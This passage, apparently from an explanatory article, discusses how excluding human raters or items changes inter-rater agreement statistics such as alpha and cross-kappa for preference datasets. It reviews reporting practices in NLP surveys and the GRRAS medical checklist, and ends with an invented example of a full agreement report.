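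A second pool can also show whether the raters left after an exclusion still represent the original population. Suppose a developer drops the two of ten raters who prefer short answers, and the remaining eight have an alpha of 1. A large new pool with the original mix of tastes would match the eight 80% of the time, for a cross-kappa of 0.6. The drop from 1 to 0.6 shows that the alpha measured after the exclusion doesn't apply to the population the raters came from.

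Normalized cross-kappa would hide this. Agreement within the new pool is 0.36, so normalized cross-kappa is 0.6 / √(1 × 0.36) = 1. It is 1 because the majority in both pools always prefers the same response, however large the minority is. Developers who want to know the effect of excluding raters should look at unnormalized cross-kappa.

Because replicating a whole dataset is expensive, Wong and colleagues suggest giving a random subset to trusted raters, with at least two judgments per item. If the original raters agree with each other much more than the trusted raters do, Wong and colleagues suspect collusion or oversimplified instructions. If raters or items were excluded from the original data, that selection is another likely explanation for the higher agreement.

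### What published datasets and guidelines report

Of the 591 dataset papers that Klie and colleagues reviewed, 298 used people to label or write text. Of these 298 papers,

- 156 (52%) reported some measure of agreement.
- 46 (15%) filtered out labeled items, and 29 of them did so based on agreement.
- 39 (13%) removed raters whose work was poor.
- None reported a confidence interval for agreement.

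These counts depend on what authors chose to mention, so exclusions are probably more common than the counts suggest. The survey recorded which coefficient each paper used, its value and the size of any subset, but not whether the authors calculated it before or after excluding anything. One person coded all the papers, with repeated checks, so agreement between coders can't be reported for the survey itself.

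Authors who calculated agreement on only part of a dataset used a median sample of 200 items. Klie and colleagues recommend at least about 500. They advise developers to find out why raters disagree before filtering on agreement, to inspect the affected items by hand, and, where possible, to improve the instructions instead of filtering. They also want authors to publish each rater's answers along with the combined labels, which would let readers run most of these checks themselves. Their list of what a dataset paper should report includes the raters' backgrounds, the sample sizes and the coefficients, but not exclusions.

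*Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), a newer survey of reporting, covers papers from 2018 to 2025 and records whether each paper describes discarding judgments or dropping raters. It records this only as yes or no, so exclusions based on an attention check count the same as removing people who disagree with the majority.

In *Counting on Consensus*, James advises authors to give confidence intervals, account for missing data, and report how widely labels vary as well as how well raters agree. James also recommends describing how developers recruited and trained their raters. The guide doesn't discuss excluding raters or items after collection, but a reader who followed its advice on label variation would at least notice if a filter had removed most of that variation.

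Medicine has had a checklist since 2011, the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies (GRRAS). Its 15 items cover both the planned and actual numbers of raters, subjects and repeated observations. Comparing the two would reveal many exclusions that dataset papers leave out. The checklist also covers how the researchers drew their sample, whether raters worked independently, and how uncertain the estimates are. It doesn't include the reasons for exclusions or the level of agreement before them.

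Oster, Carney and colleagues (2013), in *Development of a diagnostic test set to assess agreement in breast pathology*, followed the checklist and went further on exclusions. They excluded 48 biopsies and gave a count for each reason, including 40 with damaged slides or too little tissue and five with the wrong kind of tissue. When the three experts on their panel disagreed about a diagnosis, they discussed the case until they reached a consensus instead of dropping it. This kept difficult cases in the test, which the team planned to use to measure how well other pathologists agree. They warn that choosing only high-quality cases can bias such a study.

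A reporting checklist also can't repair a poor design. *Experience Applying the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies (GRRAS)* describes the checklist as very helpful, but urges researchers to settle the rater population and the analysis before they start. Researchers are now revising GRRAS, and *Developments in the field of reliability and agreement studies* (Pittelkow, Mönch and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan to review criticisms of it and newer methods in health, psychology and education. A requirement to report agreement before and after exclusions would fit their aim of giving readers the information to judge a study's risk of bias.

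### A model report

For an invented preference dataset, a full report could be as short as this:

Sixty graduates from the United States and Canada, hired through one company, compared chatbot responses to 2,000 requests in English, with three independent judgments on each comparison. Alpha for which response was better was 0.38 before any exclusions (95% interval 0.35 to 0.41). Under rules fixed in advance, the team removed four raters who failed at least three of ten questions with known answers. The other 56 redid the removed raters' 390 judgments (6.5% of the total), which raised alpha to 0.42. The team then dropped 120 requests that an editor, who had not seen the votes, marked as ambiguous. This left 94% of the comparisons and an alpha of 0.44. For training, the team also dropped every comparison on which the three raters disagreed, leaving 1,090 of 1,880 (58%). Alpha on these is 1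 by construction. Applying the same rule to shuffled judgments also gives an alpha of 1, and keeps 25% of the comparisons. Twenty new graduates from the same company judged a random 500 of the 1,090, with two working independently on each comparison. Their alpha was 0.57 (95% interval 0.50 to 0.64), and it stayed between 0.54 and 0.60 when any one of them was left out. Unlike the 0.38, which covers all the raters and requests before exclusions, the 0.57 describes similar graduates judging clear requests on which three others have already agreed.
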